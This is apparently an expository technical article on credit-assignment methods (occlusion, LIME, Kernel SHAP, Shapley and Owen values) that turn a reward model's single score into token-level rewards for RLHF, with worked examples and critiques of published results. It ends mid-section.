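# Occlusion and substitution methods for attributing reward-model scores to individual tokens

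## How altering a response and re-scoring it assigns credit to tokens

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to track how much a person would like the response or whether it is correct. AI developers use these numbers to train language models. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a typical answer has hundreds of them. The single score doesn't show how much each token contributed, so a score of 3.5 might come mostly from a correct fact in the second sentence or from a polite phrase at the end.

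Occlusion and substitution methods try to estimate how much each part of a response contributes to its score, using only the reward model's inputs and outputs. They delete, blank out or replace a piece of the response, score the altered text with the same model, and treat the change in score as that piece's contribution. Researchers use the results to explain what affects a reward model's scores and to give a language model in training more detailed feedback than one number per answer.

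### Where the single score comes from

Most reward models learn from comparisons. A person (or another language model) looks at two responses to the same prompt x and picks the better one, so the training data hold a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ but no absolute grades. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores to choices. It sets the probability that a judge prefers y⁺ at

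σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and training adjusts the network to minimise the negative logarithm of that probability. If both responses get the same score, the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. It falls towards zero as the preferred response pulls ahead.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding one constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and *OR Else* (2026) concludes that the zero of the scale is arbitrary. A score of 3.5 therefore means very little on its own, but the difference between two scores for the same prompt can be converted to a probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 0.5 corresponds to a 62% chance that a judge prefers the higher-scoring text, and a difference of 3.0 to a 95% chance. Methods that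 compare a response with an altered copy of itself can use this difference because any constant cancels. However, the reward model was trained on pairs of finished responses, and the altered copy may be an out-of-distribution input, meaning a kind of text that rarely or never appeared in training.

The usual architecture explains why there is one score and why it sits at the end. Developers take a language model and attach a small linear layer that converts its internal state at the last real token into a single number. These models process text from left to right, so the last position is the only one whose state can depend on the whole response. (Other designs exist. *GRAM* (2025) contrasts the scalar design with generative reward models, in which a language model reads both responses and predicts a label such as "A" for the better one.)

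The layer that scores the final token can also be applied at every earlier token to track how the score changes, but standard training doesn't optimize those earlier outputs, and they are close to noise. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained ordinary reward models on seven base models and tested whether the output halfway through each response could identify the better of two responses. Accuracy ranged from 48% to 60%, where chance is 50%. At the final token, it ranged from 84% to 94%. Adding two terms to the training loss that push each intermediate output towards the eventual score raised halfway accuracy from 60% to 89% for the largest model, but only from 52% to 58% for one of the small models.

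Even a well-behaved running score measures something different from occlusion. The change in the running score at each token shows how adding that token changed the expected final score, before any later text was written. Occlusion removes the token from the finished response and measures how much the final score depends on it with all the later text in place. A sentence that opens an argument might raise the running score only slightly when it is added, even if removing it from the finished response would change the final score a lot.

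### One number for several hundred tokens

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model under training is the policy, and each token it writes is an action. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) describe a sparse reward, which is zero at every token except the last, where it equals the reward model's score, r(x, y). Implementations often add a penalty at each token for drifting away from the starting model, but Chan and colleagues note that this penalty carries no information about how to raise the reward model's score.

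The problem is easiest to see in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm. GRPO samples several responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score and divides by a common scale. The result is the response's advantage, which GRPO assigns equally to every token in the response. A typical RLHF response has about 500 tokens, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models. If such a response contains one false sentence but still beats its group's average, the update reinforces the false sentence along with everything else. Over enough samples, the false sentence should appear more often in weak responses than in strong ones, and the error should average out, but this uses extra samples to learn something that could perhaps be found directly with the reward model. *Towards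 better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) links such sparse rewards to inefficient learning and to training runs that settle on mediocre policies.

That standard complaint is probably somewhat overstated, because a shared advantage does separate more valuable tokens from less valuable ones to some extent. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, measured the probability of every token before and after single GRPO steps, and found that nearly half the tokens moved in the opposite direction to their response's advantage. They attribute this to interference between updates to identical tokens, mostly where the policy was unsure of the token. If a phrase appears in both good and bad responses, the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel, while a phrase found mainly in good responses becomes more likely.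 In both good and bad responses, tokens that gained probability also had higher estimated value than tokens that lost it.

However, the experiments used right-or-wrong rewards on reasoning problems, not learned preference scores, and the sorting needs good and bad responses to the same prompt to compare. Altering a single response can, at least in principle, separate the effects of two phrases that always appear together, which the sorting cannot do.

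A dense reward, unlike a sparse one, gives the policy feedback at many tokens of the response. Process reward models provide finer feedback by scoring each reasoning step, but training them normally requires labels for the steps. Redistribution needs fewer labels because it takes the score that an ordinary reward model already gives and divides it among the tokens. The rule for dividing the score determines how much credit each token receives.

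### The occlusion score

Split the response into units, which may be tokens, phrases, sentences or other spans. The occlusion score of unit i is the score of the original minus the score without that unit:

r(x, y) − r(x, y without unit i)

With the prompt unchanged, a unit's value is positive if the response scores higher with the unit than without it, and negative if the response scores lower with it.

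Scoring a response "without unit i" requires choosing what to do at the unit's position. The table shows three ways of removing "superb" from a short review.

| Operation | Replacement for "superb" | Text that the reward model scores |
|---|---|---|
| (original) | – | The film was superb and moving. |
| Delete | nothing | The film was and moving. |
| Mask | a blank or a null token | The film was ____ and moving. |
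| Resample | words drawn from a language model | The film was slow and moving. The film was funny and moving. (and so on, averaging the scores) |

Deleting a word shortens the text, shifts every later word to a new position, and can also break the grammar. Masking keeps the length but replaces the word with a mask or null token, which wouldn't appear in ordinary writing. A null token is chosen to carry as little content as possible, such as the padding token that fills out short inputs. Resampling replaces the word with one proposed by a language model, which keeps the sentence readable but changes the comparison. If the model replaces "superb" with "brilliant", the score may hardly move, and "superb" will look unimportant even though the praise it expresses matters a lot.

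None of these choices is neutral. Sarpong and Commey (2026) make this the central claim of *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs. They argue that every such method has to specify what the absence of an input means, and that two methods can disagree about the same prediction without either being wrong. For example, deleting "superb" compares the response's score with and without the word, while resampling compares "superb" with other words that could have appeared in its place. A study that reports occlusion scores without naming the replacement therefore leaves those scores only partly defined.

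The idea came from image recognition. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. Covering a dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and when the face was hidden but a nearby ball was visible, the top label became "tennis ball". Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, measured how removing a word changed the log-likelihood a sentiment classifier gave the correct label. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) applied span masking to credit assignment in policy training, where the method is attractive because it needs only forward passes through a model and no newly generated text.

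The size of the occluded unit affects the attribution map. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which used occlusion maps of images as a comparison, tried masks from 10 to 90 pixels wide and settled on 35 as a fair compromise between sharp and smooth results. The same choice arises with reward models, where the unit can be a single token or a whole sentence.

An occlusion score is negative when the text scores higher without the unit. Li and colleagues used negative scores to find a classifier's mistakes. In a favourable review of "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", erasing "bonehead" made the classifier more confident of the right answer, so the word had evidently misled it. They could conclude this only because they knew the right answer. A reward model's score has no correct value to check against, so a negative occlusion score doesn't show whether the unit was a flaw in the response or the reward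 model was wrong to penalise it.

### Why single removals do not add up

Return to the review and treat "superb" as unit A and "moving" as unit B. Suppose that a reward model gives these scores:

| Units in place | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| A ("superb") only | 3.0 |
| B ("moving") only | 3.0 |
| Both | 3.5 |

Removing A from the full text lowers the score from 3.5 to 3.0, so A's occlusion score is 0.5. B's is also 0.5, for a total of 1.0. But together the two words raise the score by 3.0, from 0.5 to 3.5. The occlusion scores account for only a third of this effect because, once the review contains one word of praise, a second adds little to this reward model's score.

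The opposite error appears when units depend on each other. Sarpong and Commey use f = x₁ × x₂, with both inputs equal to 1, as a running example. Setting either input to zero changes the output from 1 to 0, so each gets an occlusion score of 1, and the scores total 2 even though the original output was only 1. In a text, a formula and the number substituted into it might behave this way if the reward model gives no reward for either one alone.

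One line of algebra covers both cases. Write v for the score with the given units in place. The two occlusion scores then add up to the joint effect of the pair plus an interaction term:

v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

For the review, the interaction is 3.5 − 3.0 − 3.0 + 0.5 = −2.0. Adding it to the 3.0 drop from removing both units gives 1.0, the observed sum of the two single-removal drops. For the product, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and adding it to the joint drop of 1 gives the observed sum of 2. Single removals are exact for a pair only when the interaction is zero. They undercount units that can substitute for each other and overcount units that depend on each other.

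Rescaling the scores to add up to the right total does not fix this. Suppose the review also had a clause C that adds 0.8 to the score regardless of the other text. Its occlusion score is 0.8, higher than the 0.5 each for "superb" and "moving", although either word on its own would add 2.5. A dense reward built from these scores would give the largest reward to C, the least valuable of the three. If a response repeats a point exactly and the reward model credits it only once, both statements get an occlusion score of zero.

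Li and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in their classifiers' inputs. In one set of word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words), a single dimension dominated nearly every task. When they removed it and retrained, a different dimension became dominant, and when they removed both, the retrained models performed as well as before. Because they retrained each time, the result concerns redundant information in the input more than the behaviour of one fixed model. Still, it is a reason not to treat the size of a removal effect as a measure of how much information a unit carries.

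The obvious remedy is to remove units together as well as one at a time. A coalition is the set of units left in place after the others are removed, and the table above lists the scores of all four coalitions of two units. Ten units have 1,024 coalitions, so scoring every one soon becomes impractical as the number of units grows. The Shapley value is the best-known way to condense those scores into one number per unit. It averages a unit's marginal contribution over all orders in which the units could be added.

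### Explaining the reward model and teaching the policy

An auditor wants to know what affects the reward model's score, while someone training a policy wants to know which tokens the policy should learn to produce. Occlusion scores help answer the auditor's question directly, subject to the problems of interaction and replacement, but they are less directly relevant to the trainer's question, even if every token's contribution is measured perfectly.

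If a reward model overvalues flattery, deleting "What a wonderful question!" might lower a response's score by two points. The phrase's occlusion score of 2.0 is then a correct explanation, and useful to whoever has to fix the reward model. Used as a training signal, however, it teaches the policy to flatter. A single score at the end of the response would also reward flattery, but it wouldn't assign the credit specifically to those tokens.

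Even when the reward model is sound, there is a second gap between a token's occlusion score and the credit that is useful for training. Training shifts probability among the tokens the policy might write at a given point, so a token should be compared with the policy's own alternatives, which don't include a blank. Deleting "Paris" from "The capital of France is Paris" would presumably lower the score sharply, but if the policy already writes "Paris" 99% of the time, there is almost nothing left to learn at that token. Occlusion also holds the rest of the response fixed, whereas a policy that had chosen a different word would have continued differently. Zhang defines credit as an expected difference in outcome between the actual unit and a declared reference, under a declared procedure for everything that follows, and argues that changing the reference or the procedure changes the quantity.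 On that view, predictive value and causal contribution are different quantities, and calling both "credit" invites confusion.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, built a training method around this gap. For each token, they compute one vector for how the policy's output would have to move to raise the reward model's score, and another for how reinforcing the sampled token actually moves it. The token's credit is the inner product of the two vectors, so it is large when both are long and point in similar directions. If the policy is already almost certain to write a token, reinforcing it barely moves the output, so its credit is close to zero however heavily the score depends on it.

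Hu and colleagues compared the direction-aware method with other ways of dividing the reward, starting every run from the same 14-billion-parameter model and measuring win rates against reference answers on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions. The direction-aware method reached 49.6%, plain GRPO 37.4%, and P2T, which estimates the effect of replacing each token from the reward model's gradients, 36.4%. When they kept only the lengths of the two directions and ignored whether the directions agreed, the win rate fell to 1.5%, below the model's 7.0% before reinforcement learning. RED, which assigns each token the change in score between successive prefixes of the response, reached 13.2%, about what one might expect if ordinary reward models' outputs in mid-response are as noisy as Nikulkov found.

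These figures come from the paper that proposes the direction-aware method, and the size of the gain varies widely. On the instruction-tuned version of the same model, the method scored 73.7% against 72.8% for GRPO, a difference smaller than the spread across three random seeds. It is also a gradient method, so the comparison does not directly test deletion or masking. The collapse to 1.5% is harder to dismiss. In that run, weighting tokens by the size of their effect while ignoring its direction worked worse than treating every token alike.

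## LIME and SHAP token scores in RLHF training

One way to attribute a score is to remove many random combinations of units from a text, score each altered version, and fit a simple additive formula to the results. This is a compromise between removing units one at a time and scoring every possible combination. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used LIME and SHAP, two methods that grew out of this idea, to give every token of a response its own reward during RLHF.

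### Fitting a line to masked texts

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to check whether a classifier gets its answers for sensible reasons. One of their classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that, for one post, the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

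For a reward model, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Split the response into d units. Describe any altered version by a list of zeros and ones, where zᵢ = 1 if unit i is still in place.
2. Draw a number s between 1 and d at random, then remove s randomly chosen units.
3. Score the altered text with the reward model. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times (5,000 is LIME's default).
4. Fit the formula b + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_d z_d to the scores by least squares, with some texts counting more than others. The coefficient φᵢ is the score of unit i.

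LIME's standard text version removes every occurrence of a word at once, so a word that appears ten times gets a single coefficient. Koo and colleagues give each token position its own coefficient because a dense reward requires a separate value for each token.

For the two-word film review from the previous section, the fit has an intercept of 1.0 and a slope of 1.5 for each word when all four texts count equally.

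| Units in place | Reward-model score | Fitted score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| "superb" only | 3.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| "moving" only | 3.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Both | 3.5 | 4.0 | +0.5 |

Each slope is the average of the 2.5 points the word adds on its own and the 0.5 it adds when the other word is already there. The slopes are a better summary than the occlusion scores of 0.5. They add up to 3.0, the true joint effect of the two words, and clause C, which occlusion ranked first with 0.8, now ranks last. But every prediction is off by 0.5, a quarter of the size of the −2.0 interaction. No choice of slopes can remove these errors, because the formula has no term for interactions between units.

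### How the two methods weight the masks

LIME is meant to describe the model's behaviour close to the original text, so lightly edited versions count more. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, show that the weight of an altered text depends only on the fraction of units removed:

exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²))

The bandwidth ν, 0.25 by default, sets how quickly the weight falls as more units go.

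Kernel SHAP fits the same additive formula with different weights. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, started from properties that they wanted the scores to have. One is local accuracy, which means that the intercept and the unit scores add up to the model's actual output. Another is consistency: if the model changes so that a unit contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, its score must not fall. (Their third condition says that a feature absent from the input gets no credit.) Only the Shapley values satisfy all of these, and Lundberg and Lee proved that least squares produces exactly the Shapley values if each text has the weight

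(d − 1) / (C(d, s) · s · (d − s)),

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s units out of d. The formula gives infinite weight to the original and to the text with everything removed. In practice, as Sarpong and Commey explain, these two become hard constraints. The intercept must equal the score of the fully masked text, and the unit scores must add up to the difference between that score and the original's.

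This table shows the contrast for a response of ten units by adding up the weights of all texts with the same number of removals. The calculation uses the fact that LIME draws each number of removals equally often.

| Units removed, out of ten | Relative weight in LIME | Relative weight in Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | infinite |

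LIME and Kernel SHAP weight lightly edited texts similarly, but LIME gives nearly empty texts almost no weight, while Kernel SHAP weights them as heavily as nearly complete ones. In the film review, this makes Kernel SHAP's word scores about three times as large as LIME's. LIME's default weight nearly excludes the text with neither word. Without that text, a linear fit matches the other three exactly, with slopes of 0.5, the same as the occlusion scores. Kernel SHAP keeps both slopes at 1.5. Its constraints fix the intercept at 0.5, so the whole error falls on the one-word texts, where the formula predicts 2.0 and the true score is 3.0.

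*Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) states mathematically that different weightings lead to different, recognisable sets of coefficients, one of which is the Shapley values. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that LIME's usual weights and the Shapley weights divide non-linear effects among features quite differently.

LIME's main weakness is that nobody has a principled way to choose its bandwidth. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the coefficient of the word "came" in one document and found it negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are heuristic and so violate local accuracy, consistency or both. Kernel SHAP has a different drawback for reward models, because it gives heavy weight to responses reduced to a word or two. These are out of distribution, so their scores may mean very little.

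Either method can also fit the reward model badly. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a model may be too non-linear for a linear approximation to be faithful, even near the original text, and they suggest measuring the fit on the sampled texts and showing it to the user. Koo and colleagues don't report how well their additive formulas matched the reward model's scores.

### What Koo and colleagues computed

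An example in the paper's appendix uses the sentence "I like apples", with invented rewards for all eight combinations of present and masked words. The full sentence scores 2.1, "apples" alone scores 1.2, and the fully masked sentence scores 0. The Shapley values are 0.32 for "I", 0.62 for "like" and 1.17 for "apples", which add up to 2.1 apart from rounding.

In this example, a mask marker replaces each missing word. Koo and colleagues don't say what they used as a replacement in their training experiments, so the exact meaning of those token scores is uncertain. The choice probably matters, because both of their reward models come from the Llama family, whose vocabulary has no mask token. Such a model would receive a literal marker as a few odd characters in the middle of a sentence.

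Koo and colleagues computed the "SHAP" scores in their experiments as Owen values, rather than by fitting a line to the scores of randomly masked texts. This method arranges the tokens in a hierarchy of groups, divides the credit between large groups first, and then divides each group's credit among its members. It takes on the order of k² reward-model calls for a response of k tokens, whereas exact Shapley values would take 2^k. For LIME, they don't report how many masked texts they used per response.

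Owen values can differ from Shapley values, although Koo and colleagues write that the two provably give the same solution. The SHAP library's documentation states the equality only for linear models. Suppose that a response earns one point only if three particular tokens are all present. Each token's Shapley value is 1/3. If the hierarchy groups the first two together, the group and the third token get half a point each, so the Owen values are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The third token gets twice as much credit as each of the others purely because of the grouping.

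### Turning token scores into rewards

Koo and colleagues don't pay the token scores out directly. They first apply a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares adding up to one:

pᵢ = e^(φᵢ) / (e^(φ₁) + e^(φ₂) + … + e^(φₖ))

Each token then receives its share pᵢ of the response's reward r, mixed with the plain reward at the end of the response. With weights w₁ on the token scores and w₂ on the plain reward, where w₁ + w₂ = 1, token i gets w₁ · pᵢ · r and the last token gets a further w₂ · r. The total is still r, and Koo and colleagues offer a proof that the best policy is the same as under the plain reward, although how quickly training finds a good policy can change.

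In "I like apples", the three words have shares of 21%, 29% and 50%. With r = 2.1 and all the weight on the token scores, they receive 0.45, 0.60 and 1.05, which is a sensible order.

Subtracting 4 from every score the reward model gives produces an equally good model, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. The Shapley values depend only on differences between scores, so the shares stay at 21%, 29% and 50%. But r is now −1.9, so the words receive −0.41, −0.55 and −0.95, and the largest penalty goes to "apples", the most helpful word in the sentence.

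The cause is that a softmax discards signs. A token that lowers the score still gets a positive share of r, so it is rewarded when r is positive and penalised less than a helpful token when r is negative. Koo and colleagues describe no normalisation that would prevent this. It may have done little harm in their experiments, where the starting models already averaged 5.40 and 4.34 on the test prompts, so most rewards were probably positive. The training algorithm may also reduce the effect by comparing rewards with a learned expectation. Still, the method is fragile because adding an arbitrary constant to r can change the sign of the token rewards. Anyone applying it to another reward model would have to check what range that model's scores fall in. Using the SHAP scores themselves as token rewards would avoid the problem, because they keep their signs and already add up to r minus the score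 of the fully masked text.

The softmax also flattens the differences between tokens in long responses. If one token in a 100-token response has a score of 1.5 and the rest have scores of zero, that token accounts for the entire measured effect but receives only 4.3% of the reward, while each of the others receives just under 1%. Unless a few tokens have very large scores, the reward is divided almost equally.

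### Searching for the best mix

In their basic SHAP and LIME runs, Koo and colleagues gave the token scores 80% of the weight, following Chan and colleagues, whose method divides the reward according to how much the reward model attends to each token. They then used Bayesian optimisation to choose the weights, including weights for mixes of SHAP, LIME and attention scores.

Bayesian optimisation is useful when each trial takes a lot of computation. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, then uses the model to predict how well each untried setting would do and to estimate the uncertainty of that prediction. It picks the next setting by balancing promising regions against unexplored ones. Here, each setting was a set of weights, and its result was the average reward on held-out prompts after brief training. Koo and colleagues ran 25 trials of 80 samples each. They spread the first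 five settings evenly over the range and used the search to choose the other 20. They then used the best weights in a full training run.

Each trial resumed from the best checkpoint so far, which saved computation but made the trials hard to compare. A mix tried late started from a better policy than one tried early, so part of its advantage may have come from the order of the trials. Koo and colleagues acknowledge that the results are noisy and shift over time, and that 25 trials can't guarantee convergence.

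The paper's results suggest that the search often failed to find the best weights. Adding a third token score can't hurt if the search finds the best weights, because it could always set the new weight to zero. On the first dataset, however, the mix of SHAP, LIME and attention reached a test reward of 5.74, compared with 6.58 for SHAP and LIME without attention and 5.94 for the plain reward, which the search could also have chosen.

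### Results on two datasets

The first dataset was the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons between assistant replies. For this dataset, the policy was a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and the reward model had 3 billion parameters. The second dataset was UltraFeedback, where the preferences come from an AI judge, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 policy and a 1-billion-parameter reward model. All runs used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains a value function alongside the policy to predict future reward.

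"Test reward" in the table is the reward model's average score on test prompts. "Win rate" is the length-corrected share of AlpacaEval comparisons in which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained policy's answer to the starting model's.

| Reward used in training | HH-RLHF test reward | HH-RLHF win rate | UltraFeedback test reward | UltraFeedback win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.40 | – | 4.34 | – |
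| Sparse | 5.94 | 48.7% | 4.35 | 57.64% |
| Attention | 6.24 | 51.40% | 4.42 | 61.40% |
| SHAP | 5.91 | 53.95% | 4.46 | 53.81% |
| LIME | 5.86 | 54.36% | 4.46 | 59.20% |
| Optimised SHAP | 5.99 | 55.75% | 4.37 | 60.82% |
| Optimised LIME | 6.26 | 57.62% | 4.37 | 56.73% |
| Optimised SHAP and attention | 6.47 | 56.90% | 4.48 | 51.08% |
| Optimised SHAP and LIME | 6.58 | 56.28% | 4.51 | 64.82% |
| Optimised, all three | 5.74 | 51.00% | 4.44 | 59.64% |

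The optimised mix of SHAP and LIME did best overall, with the highest test reward on both datasets and the highest win rate on UltraFeedback. Its lead of 0.64 over the sparse reward on HH-RLHF is meaningful because, under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge would prefer the higher-scoring of two responses that far apart about 65% of the time. The lead on UltraFeedback is only 0.16, which corresponds to a preference rate of about 54%. The search selected weights by the reward model's own score, so the test rewards somewhat favour the optimised mixes. The win rates are better evidence because they come from a different judge.

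Without the search, the results are much less clear. On HH-RLHF, SHAP and LIME had slightly lower test rewards than the sparse reward, but their win rates were more than five points higher. On UltraFeedback, both had higher test rewards than the sparse reward, but LIME's win rate was 1.6 points higher and SHAP's was 3.8 points lower. Attention scores, which need no altered texts, beat both methods on HH-RLHF test reward and UltraFeedback win rate. Koo and colleagues say they didn't expect large gains from the token scores alone.

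Koo and colleagues take the HH-RLHF pattern as a sign that dense rewards avoid overfitting. The sparse reward raised the policy's score from 5.40 to 5.94, yet the trained policy lost to its starting model slightly more often than it won. The choice of prompts may partly explain this, since AlpacaEval covers more than the helpfulness data used in training. On AlpacaEval's helpfulness prompts alone, the sparse-reward policy won 56.34% (±4.03 points) of comparisons. Koo and colleagues report that figure only for the sparse reward, so the dense rewards' advantage might shrink or vanish on the prompts closest to the training data.

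That margin of error is also a reason for caution about the other win rates, many of which differ by less than four points. The results table has one figure per method, and Koo and colleagues report no repeated runs. Reinforcement learning can produce noticeably different policies from different random seeds, so a second run could easily change the ranking of the closer methods.

The most useful missing comparison is a run that divides the reward equally among all tokens. Koo and colleagues found that dense rewards greatly reduced the error of PPO's value function, which they take as a sign of more stable learning. Equal shares would probably reduce this error somewhat too, even though they carry no information about individual tokens, because halfway through a response the value function has only half the reward left to predict. Since the softmax pushes the shares towards equality, some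 of the benefit attributed to LIME and SHAP may come from giving the reward earlier. I read the table as showing that a tuned dense reward can match or beat a sparse one in this setup, but the evidence that the token scores themselves are responsible is still weak.

Another possible source of the gains is that the better policies learned to finish their answers within the length limit. Koo and colleagues print four replies to a question about treating insomnia, with scores from 4.63 for plain SHAP to 9.31 for the optimised mix of SHAP and LIME. The two lowest-scoring replies break off mid-sentence, while the two highest-scoring ones are complete. The reply that scored 8.63 also wrongly lists doxepin, a tricyclic antidepressant, among the "Z-drugs", a different class of sleeping pill.

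### Why the last token kept its credit

Koo and colleagues coloured the tokens of one UltraFeedback response by the reward each received. The prompt asked the model to choose two of three sentences to continue an unfinished story. The mix of SHAP and LIME highlighted the model's reasons for its choice, but nearly every variant still gave the final token prominent credit.

They suspect this happens because the reward model computes its score at the last token's position, so masking that token can have a large measured effect whatever it contributes to the meaning. The mixing formula is a second likely cause, because it assigns the plain reward's portion, w₂ · r, entirely to the last token. In the mix of all three token scores, the search had set that portion to zero, and the credit was spread more evenly across the response.

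## Shapley values over words, phrases and sentences (SCAR)

Koo and colleagues applied a softmax to their SHAP scores, which made them all positive. *SCAR* (Shapley Credit Assignment Rewards; Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) skips the softmax. It computes a Shapley value for each unit of a response and gives that value, positive or negative, directly to the policy as a reward. The units can be tokens, phrases or whole sentences, and using phrases or sentences takes much less computation.

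### The game and its values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, which studies how players might divide what they earn together. In SCAR, the players are the N units of a response. The value v(S) of a coalition S is the reward model's score for the text with only those units in place. The Shapley value of unit i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that lacks unit i, and |S| is the number of units in S. The second bracket is the unit's marginal contribution to that coalition. The first is the fraction of all joining orders in which exactly the units of S come before i.

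The film review from the first section has two units, so they can join in only two orders. The reward model gives 0.5 to the text with neither word, 3.0 to the text with either word alone, and 3.5 to the text with both.

| Joining order | "superb" adds | "moving" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "superb", then "moving" | 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 3.5 − 3.0 = 0.5 |
| "moving", then "superb" | 3.5 − 3.0 = 0.5 | 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5 |
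| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

These are the values Kernel SHAP gave in the previous section, and they add up to the full gain of 3.0. Each value is the 2.5 points the word adds on its own plus half of the −2.0 interaction. Splitting the interaction evenly fixes the worst failures of single removals. Two statements of the same point, which both scored zero under occlusion, now get half the credit each.

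Cao and colleagues favour the Shapley value because it is the only rule with all four of the following properties. The values add up to the total (efficiency), units that contribute equally get equal values (symmetry), the values for a sum of two games are the sums of the values for each game (linearity), and a unit that never changes the score gets a value of zero (the null-player property).

### Setting the empty text to zero

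Cao and colleagues' SCAR differs from this calculation only in setting the value of the empty coalition to zero, regardless of the score the reward model would give a blank response. In the review, the first word to join now adds 3.0 and the second still adds 0.5, so each word gets 1.75. These values add up to 3.5, the response's full score, whereas the ordinary calculation gave a total of 3.0, the gain over the blank response. Matching the full score is convenient for training because the policy receives the same total reward as it would from the sparse reward.

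The convention also distorts the values a little. The empty coalition matters only when a unit joins first, which happens in one out of every N orders. If a blank response would actually score b, the convention adds b/N to every unit's value. Even a filler word that never affects the score gets b/N, although the null-player property is meant to give such a word zero.

b depends on the arbitrary zero of the reward model's scale. After subtracting 4 from every score, "superb" and "moving" get −0.25 each, although both words still raise the score. This shift is less harmful than the softmax problem in the previous section, because all units shift by the same amount and keep their ranking. PPO's learned expectation should also absorb much of a constant shift. But the sign of a SCAR reward can still mislead, because a helpful unit can get a negative reward if blank text scores well below zero,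 and a harmful unit can get a positive one if blank text scores well above zero.

Cao and colleagues illustrate the method with a film review that opens with scenes "disturbing to sit through" and ends by calling the story "deeply powerful and moving". The sparse reward gives 10.0 at the end. SCAR assigns +4.0 to "moving" and +2.2 to "powerful", and all four words of "disturbing to sit through" get negative rewards. The overall pattern is sensible, but the sizes of the negative rewards are less so, since "sit" gets −1.8 and "disturbing" only −0.5.

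### Blanks, phrases and groups

To score a coalition, SCAR replaces the missing units with blank spaces and leaves the other units in place. Ideally, Cao and colleagues would keep the coalition's units fixed, have the policy generate the rest, and average the resulting scores. They use blanks as a practical approximation, and they list as a limitation that the reward model has to score incomplete text meaningfully.

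*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, a thesis proposal by one of SCAR's authors, criticises earlier dense rewards for relying on partial responses, which are out-of-distribution inputs, and presents SCAR as a solution. This is doubtful, because although SCAR divides the score of a finished response, every coalition it scores except the complete one is missing parts of the response.

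Cao and colleagues choose the size of the units according to the length of the response:

- Tokens, for very short responses.
- Phrases, for medium-length ones. A constituency parser, a program that breaks a sentence into nested grammatical parts, finds the noun phrases, verb phrases and so on.
- Sentences, for long responses.

SCAR gives each unit's Shapley value as a reward at the unit's last token. It can also mix in the ordinary reward, which is the full score given at the response's last token. With a mixing weight α between 0 and 1, the policy receives α times the Shapley rewards plus (1 − α) times the ordinary reward, along with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Cao and colleagues used α = 1.0 for summarisation and 0.8 for their other two tasks.

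Exact Shapley values still take too much computation with larger units, since 20 phrases have more than a million coalitions. SCAR therefore uses Owen values, as Koo and colleagues did for tokens. This method groups the units and considers only orders in which the members of each group join one after another. When a unit's contribution is measured, any of the other units in its group may be present, but every other group must be entirely present or absent.

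Take 12 units in four groups of three. They have 4,096 coalitions, but the Owen values need only 208 of them: 16 that consist of whole groups, and 192 in which exactly one group is incomplete. Nesting groups inside larger groups reduces the number further and brings the cost down to the quadratic growth described in the previous section. (The formula in the thesis proposal leaves out the division within each group. Taken literally, it would give every member the whole group's credit, although the accompanying text describes the method correctly.)

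Owen values add up to the full score, but they can divide it differently from Shapley values, as the three-token example in the previous section showed. Grouping words by grammar is reasonable because words in the same phrase often depend on each other. Cao and colleagues don't report how close their Owen values came to the exact Shapley values, which they could have checked on short responses.

### Does the best policy stay the same?

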